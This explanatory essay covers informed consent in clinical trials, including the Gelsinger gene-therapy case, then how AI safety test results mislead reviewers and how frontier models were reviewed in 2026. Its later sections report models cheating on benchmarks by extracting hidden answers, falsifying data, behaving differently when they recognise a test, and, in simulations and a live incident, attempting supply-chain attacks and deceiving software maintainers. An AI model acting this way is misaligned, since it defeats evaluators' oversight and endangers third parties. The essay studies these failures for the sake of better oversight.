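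Finally, somebody has to enforce the stop, preferably somebody who does not profit from continuing. Letting permission expire makes this easier. In the European Union, a conditional approval, the nearest equivalent of accelerated approval, lasts one year unless it is renewed, so the company has to keep making its case. Even then, ending an approval can be slow. The EMA's experts first advised against renewing Translarna, a drug for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, in September 2023, after further trials had failed to confirm its benefit. The European Commission asked them to reconsider, and did not end the approval until March 2025.

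## What studies of informed consent show

Even the most cautious trial must expose someone to the innovation first, and that person has to agree to take part. *Participants' understanding of informed consent in clinical trials over three decades* (Tam, Huy and colleagues, 2015) lists what valid consent requires. The volunteer must be capable of making the decision and free from pressure. The researchers must disclose the study's purpose, risks, possible benefits and alternatives. The volunteer must understand how this information applies to them, and then decide.

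Volunteers learn about a study's risks from the investigators, who also supply the ethics committee's evidence. If that evidence is wrong, the committee approves a misleading form and the volunteers sign it. Their consent is therefore not an independent safeguard against such errors, however many of them sign, even though they have more at stake than any regulator or committee.

### Jesse Gelsinger

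Jesse Gelsinger, an 18-year-old, had a mild form of ornithine transcarbamylase deficiency, an inherited disorder that lets ammonia build up in the blood. Diet and drugs generally controlled it. In September 1999 he joined a gene-therapy trial at the University of Pennsylvania, in which doctors infused a modified virus carrying a working gene into the liver. The Phase 1 trial was meant to find a safe dose, and the investigators did not expect participants to benefit. Gelsinger was the second person to receive the highest dose. His immune system reacted severely to the virus, his organs failed, and he died four days after the infusion.

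The investigators originally planned to treat dying newborns, who had the most to gain. According to Steinbrook, in *The Gelsinger Case*, they switched to adults with mild disease partly because such adults were better able to consent than the parents of dying children. Side effects would also be easier to recognise in people who were not dying. The wish for better consent therefore helped shift the risk to healthier people, who had more to lose.

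The consent form warned that the virus could cause liver inflammation, which could be life-threatening and might require a transplant. Gelsinger told his father that the worst that could happen was that he would die and perhaps help doctors save sick babies. But the form left out much of what the investigators had learned since the trial began. In a February 2002 notice to James Wilson, the trial's sponsor, the FDA said that a monkey given the virus in October 1998 had developed a dangerous clotting disorder. Two others given related viruses became so ill that they had to be put down. Three weeks after the first monkey's infusion, the team treated another volunteer without changing the form. The team never added the severe liver reactions of earlier volunteers, or the chills, nausea and vomiting that most of them had suffered. The Daily Pennsylvanian's *Penn researchers admit lapses in gene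 study* (1999) reported a further allegation that the team had removed a reference to animal deaths from the form.

A volunteer who knew about the monkey deaths might still have agreed to take part. Steinbrook notes that Gelsinger's dose was about one-fifteenth of the dose at which monkeys had died, and that monkeys given a dose like his had suffered only minor liver damage. The handling of earlier reactions in humans is harder to excuse, because under the protocol a single severe reaction should have halted the trial, and the FDA counted several before Gelsinger arrived. He should not have received the infusion in any case, because his liver function that day was too poor to meet the entry rules.

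Penn's ethics committee lacked the information to see that the consent form needed a stronger warning. According to the FDA, Wilson first reported to the committee that no volunteers had had side effects, although all three treated by then had had mild or moderate reactions. In 1998 and 1999 he reported no significant toxicity, although some volunteers had had severe liver reactions.

### Money, penalties and reforms

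Wilson had helped found Genovo, a company with rights to his discoveries, and he and his family owned 30% of it. Penn owned 3.2%. Genovo gave Wilson's institute more than $4 million a year. The consent form stated in one sentence that Wilson, Penn and Genovo had a financial interest in a successful outcome. This was more than most forms of the time disclosed, but the form gave no amounts. When another company agreed to buy Genovo in 2000, Wilson's share was worth about $13.5 million on paper, though the stock later plummeted.

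Wilson said that money had played no role in any clinical decision, and Penn said that he had not recruited, treated or obtained consent from any participant. Even if both statements are true, Wilson helped design the trial and analyse its results, and he approved the material the committee read. Volunteers might have been more suspicious if they had been told about the $13.5 million, but they still would not have known about the liver reactions.

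No court or hearing ruled on the FDA's charges. Wilson acknowledged in 2001 that the form should have included several of the missing warnings, but he contested many other allegations. The Justice Department settled with the investigators and their institutions in 2005, according to the University of Pennsylvania Almanac's *U.S. Settles Case of Gene Therapy Study That Ended With Teen's Death* (2005). Penn paid $517,496, and Children's National Medical Center, which employed another investigator, paid $514,622. Wilson agreed not to sponsor an FDA-regulated trial for five years, and none of the investigators or institutions admitted wrongdoing.

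After Gelsinger's death, regulators reminded gene-therapy researchers that they had to report serious side effects, and the NIH soon received nearly 700 reports, some about earlier deaths. In 2000 the government set up an office to protect research participants, and in 2004 it set up a public database of gene-therapy trials. Penn barred investigators from holding significant stakes in companies that sponsor their trials, unless a committee grants an exception, and increased the staff supporting its ethics committees from 5 to 23. These reforms mostly concern what committees and regulators find out. That focus is sensible because volunteers can't be told about a reaction that nobody reported.

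### Mistaking research for treatment

Three months after his son's death, Paul Gelsinger learned at a public meeting that the therapy had never been shown to work in people. He later wrote that his conversations with one of the investigators had led him to believe it was working. Ethicists call a serious overestimate of benefit or underestimate of risk a therapeutic misestimation. *Therapeutic misunderstandings in modern research* distinguishes this from the therapeutic misconception, in which a participant doesn't understand how research differs from ordinary care. In ordinary care a doctor chooses a treatment to suit the patient, but a trial may assign treatments at random, fix the dose and keep the doctor from knowing which treatment each patient gets.

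The psychiatrist Paul Appelbaum and his colleagues introduced the idea of the therapeutic misconception in the early 1980s, after interviewing psychiatric patients. Psychiatric News' *Therapeutic Misconception* recounts an interview with a college-educated woman in a trial of two drugs and a placebo. She correctly explained that a lottery would decide who got which treatment. But when the interviewer asked how her own medication would be chosen, she said, "I hope it isn't by chance", and eventually concluded that it would not be. In a 1987 survey of 88 people in psychiatric studies, 40% expected the researchers to assign treatments according to patients' needs.

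In *Therapeutic misconception in clinical research*, Appelbaum, Lidz and Grisso (2004) looked for the same mistake in other fields of medicine. They interviewed 225 people in 44 trials, most of them not psychiatric, and judged that 62% had the misconception, according to *Assessment of Therapeutic Misconception in Older Schizophrenia Patients With a Brief Instrument*. About half had unreasonable beliefs about how they would benefit, and 31% were wrong about how much the treatment would be tailored to them. In *Therapeutic misconception and the appreciation of risks in clinical trials*, Lidz, Appelbaum and colleagues (2004) asked 155 participants about the drawbacks of taking part. Nearly a quarter named none, and only 13.5% named one that came from the research design, such as the chance of getting a placebo.

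Critics think such figures exaggerate the problem. The psychiatrist Scott Kim argues in *Therapeutic misconception not well understood* that seriously ill people naturally talk about their hope of benefit, but "this doesn't mean they do not know what they're getting into". Appelbaum's later questionnaire counts people as mistaken if they agree that a researcher's most important task is to make sure the research helps those who take part, but some may agree because they think researchers ought to behave that way. Henderson, Churchill and colleagues (2007) complained in *Clinical Trials and Medical Care* that researchers had not agreed on a definition of therapeutic misconception, which makes rates from different studies hard to compare. The woman who hoped her assignment wasn't by chance is better evidence than the percentages, because she understood random assignment and still did not believe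 it applied to her.

### How much participants understand

Tam and colleagues pooled 103 studies of what trial participants, or the parents of child participants, had understood:

| What they were asked about | Share who understood |
|---|---|
| Freedom to withdraw at any time | 75.8% |
| Possible benefits | 74.0% |
| Risks and side effects | 67.0% |
| That the trial compared treatments | 62.9% |
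| Placebo | 53.3% |
| Random assignment | 52.1% |

Only 54.9% of participants could name at least one risk, so some of the 67% who seemed to understand the risks may have recognised a right answer that they could not have given unprompted. Understanding did not improve over the 30 years the studies covered, even though ethics committees reviewed consent forms throughout.

Results vary widely around the averages. *The reality of informed consent* (Pietrzykowski and Smilowska, 2021) reviewed 14 studies that used written questionnaires. The share of participants who understood random assignment ranged from 10% to 96%. The share who understood the risks ranged from 7% in a malaria vaccine trial in Mali to 100% in one group of Italian patients, who could look up the answers in the consent form. Some researchers asked their questions within an hour of consent and others up to five years later,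 so low scores partly reflect forgetting. Forgetting matters less if volunteers understood the risks when they signed, but those who no longer remember the risks are less able to judge whether to withdraw.

Participants often overestimate how well they understand a trial. In an Argentine study in the same review, 51% rated their knowledge of the trial as high, but only 14% scored high when tested. If an ethics committee asks volunteers whether they understood the consent form, many who did not will therefore say that they did.

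### Trials of better explanations

Adam Nishimura and colleagues (2013) reviewed randomised tests of 54 ways to help participants understand research in *Improving understanding in the research informed consent process*. Longer conversations with a member of staff raised understanding scores by about half a standard deviation, enough to move someone from the middle of the original group to above about 70% of it. Videos and other multimedia had a smaller average effect, which could have been chance. Rewritten consent forms appeared to raise scores by 1.73 standard deviations, but fewer than half of the individual tests found a significant improvement, so a few very large results probably inflated the average.

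A much larger study by Christine Grady and colleagues (2017) had less encouraging results. It compared short and standard consent forms at clinics recruiting more than 4,000 people for an HIV trial. About 80% of participants understood random assignment whichever form their clinic used. Shortening a form may save time without improving understanding much.

Christopher, Appelbaum and colleagues (2017), in *Reducing therapeutic misconception*, tried explaining research itself before describing the trial. They asked 154 patients to consider joining a hypothetical trial, and showed about half of them a 12-minute presentation on why researchers assign treatments at random, limit doses and keep doctors from knowing who gets what. On a scale from 10 to 50, where higher scores mean more misconception, this group averaged 24.9 and the others 30.9, a gap of about half a standard deviation. (The article's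 abstract gives the first figure as 26.4, which would make the gap smaller.)

Investigators might worry that volunteers who understand a trial will refuse to join it. In this experiment, 52% of patients who saw the presentation were willing to take part, compared with 56% of those who didn't. The difference could easily be chance, but the experiment was too small to rule out a drop of 20 percentage points, which would matter to anyone recruiting for a real trial.

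Researchers have begun using AI to simplify consent forms, but most have measured how easy the text is to read rather than what volunteers learn from it. In *AI meets informed consent* (2025), however, more than 80% of the people surveyed said a cancer-trial summary written with GPT-4, now an old model, had improved their understanding. The Argentine study shows why that is weak evidence. A convincing test would randomly assign volunteers to the original or the simplified form and then quiz them on the risks. Even a perfect summary would contain only what the sponsor had put in the form, so a clearer version of Gelsinger's form would not have told him about the monkeys.

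### What consent is for

*Protecting Vulnerable Research Subjects in Critical Care Trials* describes consent as a way for participants to protect themselves, because a researcher's interest in good data can conflict with participants' welfare. If consent is meant to work this way, the comprehension studies are alarming, since a volunteer who can't name a single risk provides little check on bad research.

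On the other view, consent is a way of respecting a person's right to decide, even badly. The philosopher Gopal Sreenivasan argued in *The Lancet* in 2003 that researchers must disclose the facts and should try to make them clear, but that a volunteer's failure to understand them does not automatically invalidate the consent. We let people marry, borrow and vote without testing their comprehension. Ethics committees would still have to reject trials with unreasonable risks, because on this view consent is not meant to screen them out.

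Both views condemn what the FDA said happened at Penn, because withholding evidence prevents volunteers from protecting themselves and manipulates their choice. The views differ on people who receive accurate information and misread it. The evidence so far suggests that consent is a weak check. In the experiment by Christopher and colleagues, patients who were willing to join a trial had almost the same misconception scores as those who were not (27.9 and 27.8), so misunderstanding does not seem to have made them willing. The trials were hypothetical and none was especially dangerous, but a review body has little basis for expecting informed volunteers to turn down bad research.

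### The right to try

The philosopher Jessica Flanigan argues in *Pharmaceutical Freedom* (2017) that if consent is about respecting choices, a dying patient should not need a regulator's permission to take an unproven drug. Doctors must respect a patient's refusal of life-saving treatment, however unwise, so she thinks officials should also respect a decision to take a dangerous drug. Under her proposal, agencies could test and label drugs but not forbid them.

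An American appeals court ruled in 2007 that patients have no constitutional right to experimental drugs, but Congress passed a Right to Try Act in 2018. Under the Act, a patient with a life-threatening disease who has run out of approved treatments and cannot join a trial may ask a company for any drug that has completed a Phase 1 trial and is still in development. Neither the FDA nor an ethics committee has to approve the request. Montana has since dropped the requirement that the disease be life-threatening, and in 2025 it passed a law to license clinics that sell such drugs.

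Critics answer that the FDA rarely blocked access before the law. It was already allowing about 99% of requests under an older programme for seriously ill patients. The usual obstacle was the company, which may have little of the drug to spare, and the law does not require it to supply any.

A more basic objection is that nobody can give informed consent on evidence that does not exist. On the FDA's typical figures, only 8 to 10 of every 100 drugs that pass Phase 1 also get through Phase 3. A patient with months to live may reasonably accept those odds, but must rely on the company's account of them. The FDA's own early-access routes at least require the agency to look at the evidence first. The Right to Try Act also generally bars the FDA from counting bad outcomes under the Act against a drug when the company later seeks approval. Later patients may therefore learn little from those who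 took the risk.

### Risks to people who never signed

Flanigan's argument depends on the risk falling mainly on the person who chooses it. Even Gelsinger's trial did not fully meet that condition. The FDA had asked for the consent form to tell volunteers not to donate blood, eggs or sperm, and to explain that the therapy might alter their reproductive cells. Wilson confirmed in writing that he had added the warning about donation, but it never appeared in the form. Even a complete form could not have obtained consent from a future child or a recipient of donated blood.

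Most of the people put at risk by technologies used in public may not have consented to the risk. In March 2018 a self-driving car that Uber was testing in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road. The company had agreed to the test, the state had allowed it, and the safety driver had taken the job. But Herzberg did not know she was part of an experiment, as Jack Stilgoe, who studies technology policy, points out in *Who's Driving Innovation?* (2020).

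The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson argued in *Informed Consent Out of Context* (2006) that medical consent gives each patient a veto, which is fair when the patient can refuse without stopping anyone else's treatment. If everyone who might be hurt by a new road or power station had the same veto, almost nothing could be built.

Ibo van de Poel, a philosopher of technology, proposed a substitute for individual consent in *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology* (2016). He treats the introduction of a new technology as an experiment on society and sets 16 conditions for conducting it responsibly. Those running the experiment should have no other reasonable way to learn about the risks. They should contain the dangers, expand gradually, monitor what happens, and be able and willing to stop. The conditions that replace consent are that people know about the experiment, can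 influence it and can withdraw, and that a democratically legitimate body approves it. He also asks for a fair division of risks and benefits, since a majority could otherwise vote to put the danger on others.

AI fits some of these conditions badly. A person can decline to use a chatbot, but can't withdraw from a labour market or an information supply that other people's use of AI has changed. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy argues that consent to advanced AI is impossible in principle, because nobody can explain or predict such systems well enough to tell people what they would be agreeing to. He concludes that building them is an unethical experiment on everyone. Applied strictly, this standard would have ruled out many earlier technologies whose effects nobody could foresee. The argument is more persuasive when the possible harm is irreversible and worldwide, because people can't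 change their minds once they find out what they agreed to.

Others want a collective decision instead. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at nearly all mental tasks. The ban would stay until scientists broadly agreed that superintelligence could be developed safely and there was "strong public buy-in". The statement does not specify how to measure this support, or whether one country's approval would count for people elsewhere.

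The FDA set a modest precedent in 1996, when it began allowing some emergency trials on patients too ill to consent. Researchers must first consult the community where the trial will take place and publicise its risks. The community can comment, but an ethics committee still decides. Moving the decision from individuals to a committee or a legislature solves Hansson's problem of the veto but not the problem at Penn, where a committee with the authority to stop the trial relied on the sponsor to tell it that people were being hurt.

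## How AI test results can mislead a reviewer

The system card, a developer's report on its own AI model, covers two main kinds of test. Capability tests measure what a model can do, such as finding security flaws in software. Safety tests measure how it behaves when it has a chance to do something wrong, such as breaking a rule to finish a task.

The tester gives the model a set of tasks through a program called a harness, which passes on the instructions, runs the tools the model calls and controls how much of its earlier work the model can see. A scorer (a person, a script or another AI model) then marks each attempt, and the tester reports the share that succeeded. A developer that tests its own model chooses the tasks, the wording of the instructions, the tools and memory, the scoring rule and the version of the model. Many of these choices have no single right answer, and some can change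 the score several-fold.

### The harness

ARC-AGI-3, from the ARC Prize Foundation, is a set of puzzle games without instructions. The player must work out the rules and the goal by making moves, and the score compares the number of moves a model needs with the number people need. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another.

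The lower score came from ARC Prize's Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models and lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The higher score came from the Provider Adapter, which uses OpenAI's own features for preserving the model's reasoning between moves and condensing a long history. ARC Prize also tested six settings for how much the model reasoned before each move. Across both harnesses and all six settings, the same model scored from 17.5% to 99.9%. With reasoning switched off, it still scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter, well above its best result in the Standard harness.

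In July, OpenAI had complained about the Standard harness in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). Its previous leading model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had scored 13.3% on the public games. OpenAI found that the harness discarded the model's reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest moves once the record passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI switched on two settings that its products use, the score rose to 38.3%. It argued that a test should match the product people use. ARC Prize replied in effect that a plain, shared harness is the only fair way to compare companies' models, and it now publishes both scores.

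Both positions are reasonable, but readers can easily confuse the scores. According to *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, by the technology news site TNW, the comparison that spread after Astra's launch set its 99.9% against Sol's 7.8%, although only Sol's score came from the Standard harness. TNW had made the same mistake in its own coverage. On the Standard harness, Astra's score was still eight times Sol's, a very large improvement.

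A reviewer worried about dangerous abilities should give more weight to the higher score, because users will have the better set-up too. A weak harness can make a dangerous model look harmless without anyone reporting a false number, much as the sponsor in the persuasion model wins approvals with a lenient test. The computing budget matters in the same way. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, found that raising the usual cap on the computing a model may use during a test changed its measured capability.

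### Instructions and model version

The wording of a model's instructions can affect test results as much as the harness. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test in which models did office work in realistic email, browser and sales software, given ambiguous requests that could lead to mistakes. Sol caused an unintended outcome, such as an unauthorised purchase or a data leak, in 18.8% of runs. When OpenAI gave it a written policy on when to ask the user for approval, that rate fell to 8.0%, and the rate of unauthorised transactions fell from 38.0% to 7.4%. Astra's overall rate was 3.4% without the policy and 3.0% with it. OpenAI's ordinary users get the policy by default, so the results with the policy are a better guide to their risk. The results without it are more relevant to a business that builds its own product on the model and omits the policy.

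The result also depends on which version of the model is tested. Developers train the public version to refuse dangerous requests, so it may score poorly because it refuses tasks it could do. To find out what the model could do if someone got past the refusals, testers use a "helpful-only" version without that training. In some tests the choice makes little difference. When OpenAI asked Astra to predict how mutations change a protein's function, the public version scored 0.40 and a helpful-only version 0.35, both well below the warning level of 0.60 that OpenAI had set.

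### Scoring

Refusals made a much bigger difference on an older biology test, in which OpenAI asked Astra 60 multiple-choice questions about laboratory know-how that is hard to find in print. Astra got 38 right and 6 wrong, and refused or gave incomplete answers to the other 16. It scored 63% if those 16 counted as wrong and 90% if they counted as right. The warning level was 80%, so whether Astra exceeded it depended only on how those 16 were scored. SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models' knowledge of biology, leaves refused questions out of its own scores, which here would give 38 out of 44, or 86%. OpenAI used the more cautious count and kept its stricter safeguards for biology.

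Cheating is harder to score than refusal. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures a model's "time horizon", which is the length of task, based on how long it takes a person, that the model can complete with a 50% success rate. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the test has more than 100 coding tasks, which take people from a few minutes to a whole day.

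When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, the model often exploited bugs in the test or used methods that the task prohibited. In one task it extracted hidden code containing the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had tested with the same harness, and its estimate depended heavily on what it did with those attempts:

| How METR counted cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
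|---|---|---|
| As failure (its usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | Not reported |

The estimates can differ so much because they depend on how the tester counts cheating. Suppose a model tries ten long tasks, solves two honestly, cheats on six and fails two. Its success rate is 20% if cheating counts as failure and 80% if it counts as success. If the tester leaves out the six tasks on which the model cheated, the rate is 50%, but it is based on only four tasks.

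None of these rules is clearly right. A model that cheated might have been able to solve the task honestly, so counting the attempt as a failure can understate its ability. Counting it as a success credits the model with coding skill when it only found a loophole. Excluding such attempts removed all the data on several of METR's most informative long tasks. Fixing the rule in advance, as METR did, stops a tester from choosing whichever rule gives the result it prefers, but the result can still be inaccurate.

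METR did not consider any of the three figures robust. It still concluded that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models and could not fully automate AI research, relying on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other test scores that OpenAI had shared. The independent evaluator therefore relied partly on the sponsor's evidence. Sol is not an isolated case, since AISI reported in July that it had found cheating in all of its own tests of hacking ability.

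### Models that mark their own work

Developers increasingly use AI models to score tests, because a large test produces far more text than people can read. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that its model Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic noted that its own models had made the ratings. A model might overrate its own work, or might call work "led" by Claude when most people would say that Claude had only helped. Readers can't tell from this figure whether either happened. To find out, people outside the company could rate a random sample of the same work without seeing the models' ratings.

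OpenAI estimated how often Astra would misbehave in its employees' coding work. It had Astra and Sol each redo the last step of 54,218 past tasks, using an AI model to imitate the software tools' responses. OpenAI reports that its automated monitor flagged serious misbehaviour 34 times for Astra and 73 times for Sol. Because the same monitor scored both models, general harshness or leniency would not explain the difference. But the monitor judged the models by the reasoning they wrote out, and OpenAI also found that Astra was less likely than Sol to include incriminating information there. Astra's lower count may therefore mean that it behaved better, or that the monitor had less evidence to judge it by.

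### Faulty tests

Sometimes the test itself is wrong. SWE-bench Verified, until recently a standard measure of coding ability, consists of 500 problems that programmers had reported and fixed in open-source software. The model gets the report and the code from before the fix, and it passes if its solution satisfies hidden checks written for the original fix. OpenAI, which had helped to create the test, audited 138 problems that one of its models often failed, with at least six software engineers reviewing each one. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that 59.4% of the audited problems had serious flaws. Some checks required a specific function name that wasn't in the report, and others tested for features that nobody had asked for.

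That share comes to 82 problems, so at least 16% of the 500 were nearly impossible for a model to pass without inside knowledge. A model without that knowledge could hardly have scored more than about 84%. The best published score was 80.9%, which left almost no room to distinguish a good model from a better one.

The test could also inflate scores, because the solutions were public and models had seen some of them in training. OpenAI had one AI model question three others, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about the problems. All three could reproduce details of some of the original fixes, occasionally word for word. An OpenAI model had also solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible. Flawed checks lower a capable model's score while remembered answers raise it, and nobody can tell from the total score how far the two errors cancel.

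OpenAI recommended that developers switch to a newer test, SWE-bench Pro, and then audited that too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that software engineers judged 249 of the 731 tasks broken, while AI agents supervised by a researcher identified 200. OpenAI estimated the true share at about 30% and withdrew its recommendation. By then the best score had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks were broken, a model with that score must have passed at least a third of the broken ones, even if it solved every sound one. Some tasks had checks too weak to catch an incomplete solution. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the ranking company Artificial Analysis had already dropped the test because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

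Tests of dangerous abilities have similar faults. In one of OpenAI's biology tests, a model had to say which of five proteins would bind to a target, without being told how many would. A label in the test software included the words "single_true", and some early versions of the model inferred that only one would. In a hacking test called ExploitBench, Astra scored 100%, but OpenAI thinks memory may have inflated the result. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the software flaw it had been given, then succeeded by recalling a different one. OpenAI therefore built another version of the test using only flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. Astra still did much better than Sol, so much of the improvement was probably real.

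### When the model recognises the test

Even a sound and fairly scored test can mislead if the model detects that it is being tested and behaves differently. Volkswagen programmed its cars to detect emissions tests, but an AI model may learn to detect tests without anyone intending it. Researchers usually measure this ability, called evaluation awareness, by counting the runs in which the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before acting, mentions that it may be in a test.

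OpenAI and Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, studied an earlier experimental training run in which the model's rate of mentioning tests rose from 2% to 20.6%. When Apollo tested Astra in 2026, the rate was 41.1% at one reasoning setting and 50.6% at the highest. The older GPT-5.5 had a rate of 27.7% at the first of these settings. When OpenAI repeated its employees' coding tasks, the rate was 9.6% for Astra and 2.8% for Sol, compared with 0.76% in the original work, which several models had done. The newer model mentioned tests more often in both direct comparisons, but the tasks were too different for these figures to form a single trend.

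A model can have a low rate of misbehaviour in tests because it rarely misbehaves or because it often recognises that it is being tested. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of ordinary tasks but never when it recognises a test. If it recognises half of the tests, the reviewer will see a rate of 5%. If it recognises 95% of them, she will see 0.5% and may conclude that the model is 20 times safer than it is.

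Recognising a test does not always change what a model does. When OpenAI left out every coding task in which Astra or Sol had mentioned a test, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. This evidence is useful, but it can't rule out that a model recognised a test without writing that down. Recognising a test can also make a model look worse than it is, because a model that thinks it is in a game may act more carelessly than it would in real use.

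METR raised this problem before Astra's release. It took some comfort from the fact that Sol's misbehaviour was fairly obvious and that OpenAI had noticed and reported it. METR warned that it might worry more about a later model that misbehaved much less, because that model might have learned to escape detection. On most of OpenAI's tests, Astra did misbehave much less than Sol. OpenAI had built several of those tests after it finished training Astra, so the model had not simply practised them. That makes a real improvement more likely, but the scores alone can't show whether Astra misbehaves less or has learned to escape detection.

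### What outside testers found

OpenAI described Astra at launch as its "most aligned model", meaning the one that best follows its users' and developers' intentions. As evidence, it cited a test that gave models difficult or impossible hacking exercises. Sol went beyond its authorized target in 48% of runs, and Astra did so in none.

AISI had tested Astra before the release and got a less favorable result. It built a simulation in which Astra had to solve a hard hacking exercise, earlier attempts had failed, and someone seemed to have left the internet connection on by accident. Other AI models simulated the internet, so nothing Astra did could hurt anyone. Astra sometimes attempted a supply-chain attack, planting malicious code in software that other people would install. It also invented identities to deceive the software's maintainers. According to OpenAI, Astra went out of bounds like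 this in 60 of 499 runs, or 12%. When AISI's instructions ruled out the internet more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500.

OpenAI's zero and AISI's 12% can both be correct because the tests differed. OpenAI planted an off-limits target inside the exercise, while AISI offered a tempting route outside it. OpenAI acknowledged in the system card that its zero did not show that Astra would respect every limit, and it included AISI's findings there. But the launch announcement left them out, according to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*. AISI's own account, published on 28 September, found that Astra made supply chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models, although it had done better than its predecessor on OpenAI's test.

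AISI qualified its result because Astra's reasoning often mentioned that it might be in a simulation, and sometimes correctly identified mistakes in the simulation. If Astra attacked only when it had correctly concluded that the targets were fake, the result would be much weaker evidence of how it would act in real life. However, other companies' models had wrongly described real surroundings as simulated before acting outside their permitted limits.

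An accident in July 2026 had shown how a more realistic test can go wrong. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the institute gives models open internet access and turns off some safety filters to see what they can do. Its technical paper, as quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, reports 19 cases of AI agents taking unauthorised action on the live internet, found over four days in 122 attempts at two hacking exercises. Some of these actions targeted real people and organisations, though AISI knew of no actual harm. In the worst case, Anthropic's Mythos 5 opened an account on a code-sharing site and approached the maintainer of a real project as part of a supply-chain attack. AISI could not tell how far the model recognised that the maintainer was a real person.

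OpenAI replied that only two of the 19 cases involved its model, Sol, and that the instructions had listed the networks the agents were allowed to attack and several systems they were not. The accident leaves testers with a difficult choice, because a model may recognize a simulation, but a live test can harm people who never agreed to take part.

### What more access would solve

Outside evaluators worked under quite different conditions:

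| Evaluator | Model | Access | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Sol | Final and helpful-only versions, with full chain of thought | OpenAI had to approve the report |
| AISI | Astra | Pre-release version, with full chain of thought | Limited time, with some tests unfinished |
| Apollo | Astra | Near-final version for three days, with chain of thought on two | No chain of thought from Sol to compare |
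| SecureBio | Astra | Pre-release versions, including a helpful-only one | Four business days |

METR understood OpenAI's review to be a check for confidential information, and changed none of its conclusions. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, OpenAI had agreed to give SecureBio five business days for its evaluation, while a voluntary standard that some evaluators have adopted suggests that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. SecureBio cut back its plans as a result. By contrast, *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, praises OpenAI for the depth of testing it allowed. Irregular found that Astra solved 86 of 226 hacking challenges, compared with 34 for Sol.

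In a simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, about 1/200 of Sol's earlier rate of 36 in 100. Apollo did not regard the low rates in its tests as substantial evidence that Astra was well behaved, for two reasons. The testing period was short, which OpenAI could easily have fixed by extending it. Astra also often mentioned being in a test, and another month of the same tests would not have changed that.

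METR's trouble with Sol shows even more clearly that access is not enough. METR had access to the final model, to a version without the usual refusals and to the full chain of thought, but it still could not produce a usable number. It needed longer tasks that are harder to cheat on. Similarly, anyone could read the problems in SWE-bench Verified, but finding the flaws took experienced engineers and a lot of patient checking.

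Some evaluators still consider the tests informative. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how people could lose control of AI, told NPR there is fairly strong evidence that current models do not cheat in pursuit of long-term goals. But he also said it is very difficult to ensure that results mean much outside the exact settings tested.

Addressing evaluation awareness probably requires both better measurement and deeper access for evaluators. METR argues that testing a finished model before release can't show whether training has made it behave better or only made it better at avoiding detection. An evaluator would need to see inside the company's systems, including how it trains the model and what the model does in employees' everyday work. Comparing that work with the test results would serve the same purpose as the back-checks in Gujarat. But this comparison can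 begin only once people are using the model for real work, and by then a dangerous model could already have done harm.

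## How advanced AI is reviewed before release in 2026

The developer of a frontier model, one of the most capable AI systems of its time, can show it to several outside reviewers before release. Government institutes and non-profit evaluators each test some models, and a few evaluators have begun working inside the companies since September 2026. How much to trust their findings depends on who chose the reviewer, who pays it, what it can see, who decides what it publishes, and who can stop the release. Under most current arrangements, the developer decides most of these things.

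### The June executive order

On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed an executive order asking developers to let the government examine their most capable models early. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), has the director of the National Security Agency decide which models count as "covered frontier models", using a classified test of hacking ability. A model that was poor at hacking but good at designing pathogens could therefore fall outside the order.

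The developer of a covered model can give the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", organisations that receive the model early to strengthen their defences. News reports often describe the 30 days as ending at the public release, which may come later. An earlier draft of the executive order reportedly asked for up to 90 days, according to Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026). Trump pulled that draft in May, reportedly because he feared it would put American companies at a disadvantage to Chinese ones.

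The FDA also has 30 days to review an application to start a drug trial, but it can put the trial on hold. The order gives the government no such power. It expressly creates no mandatory licensing or preclearance, and developers keep control of the release date, as WilmerHale's *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models* points out. Developers do not choose or pay the reviewers, which are government agencies, but they do choose whether to take part. Arnold & Porter's lawyers note that the order mentions no consequences for staying out, which leaves agencies room to create incentives for joining.

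The White House finalised the details by the start of August and kept them confidential. Neither the government nor the companies have to publish results or disclose who took part, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The public knows that OpenAI submitted GPT-6 Astra because its chief executive, Sam Altman, said so in an interview, where he also called the process "productive".

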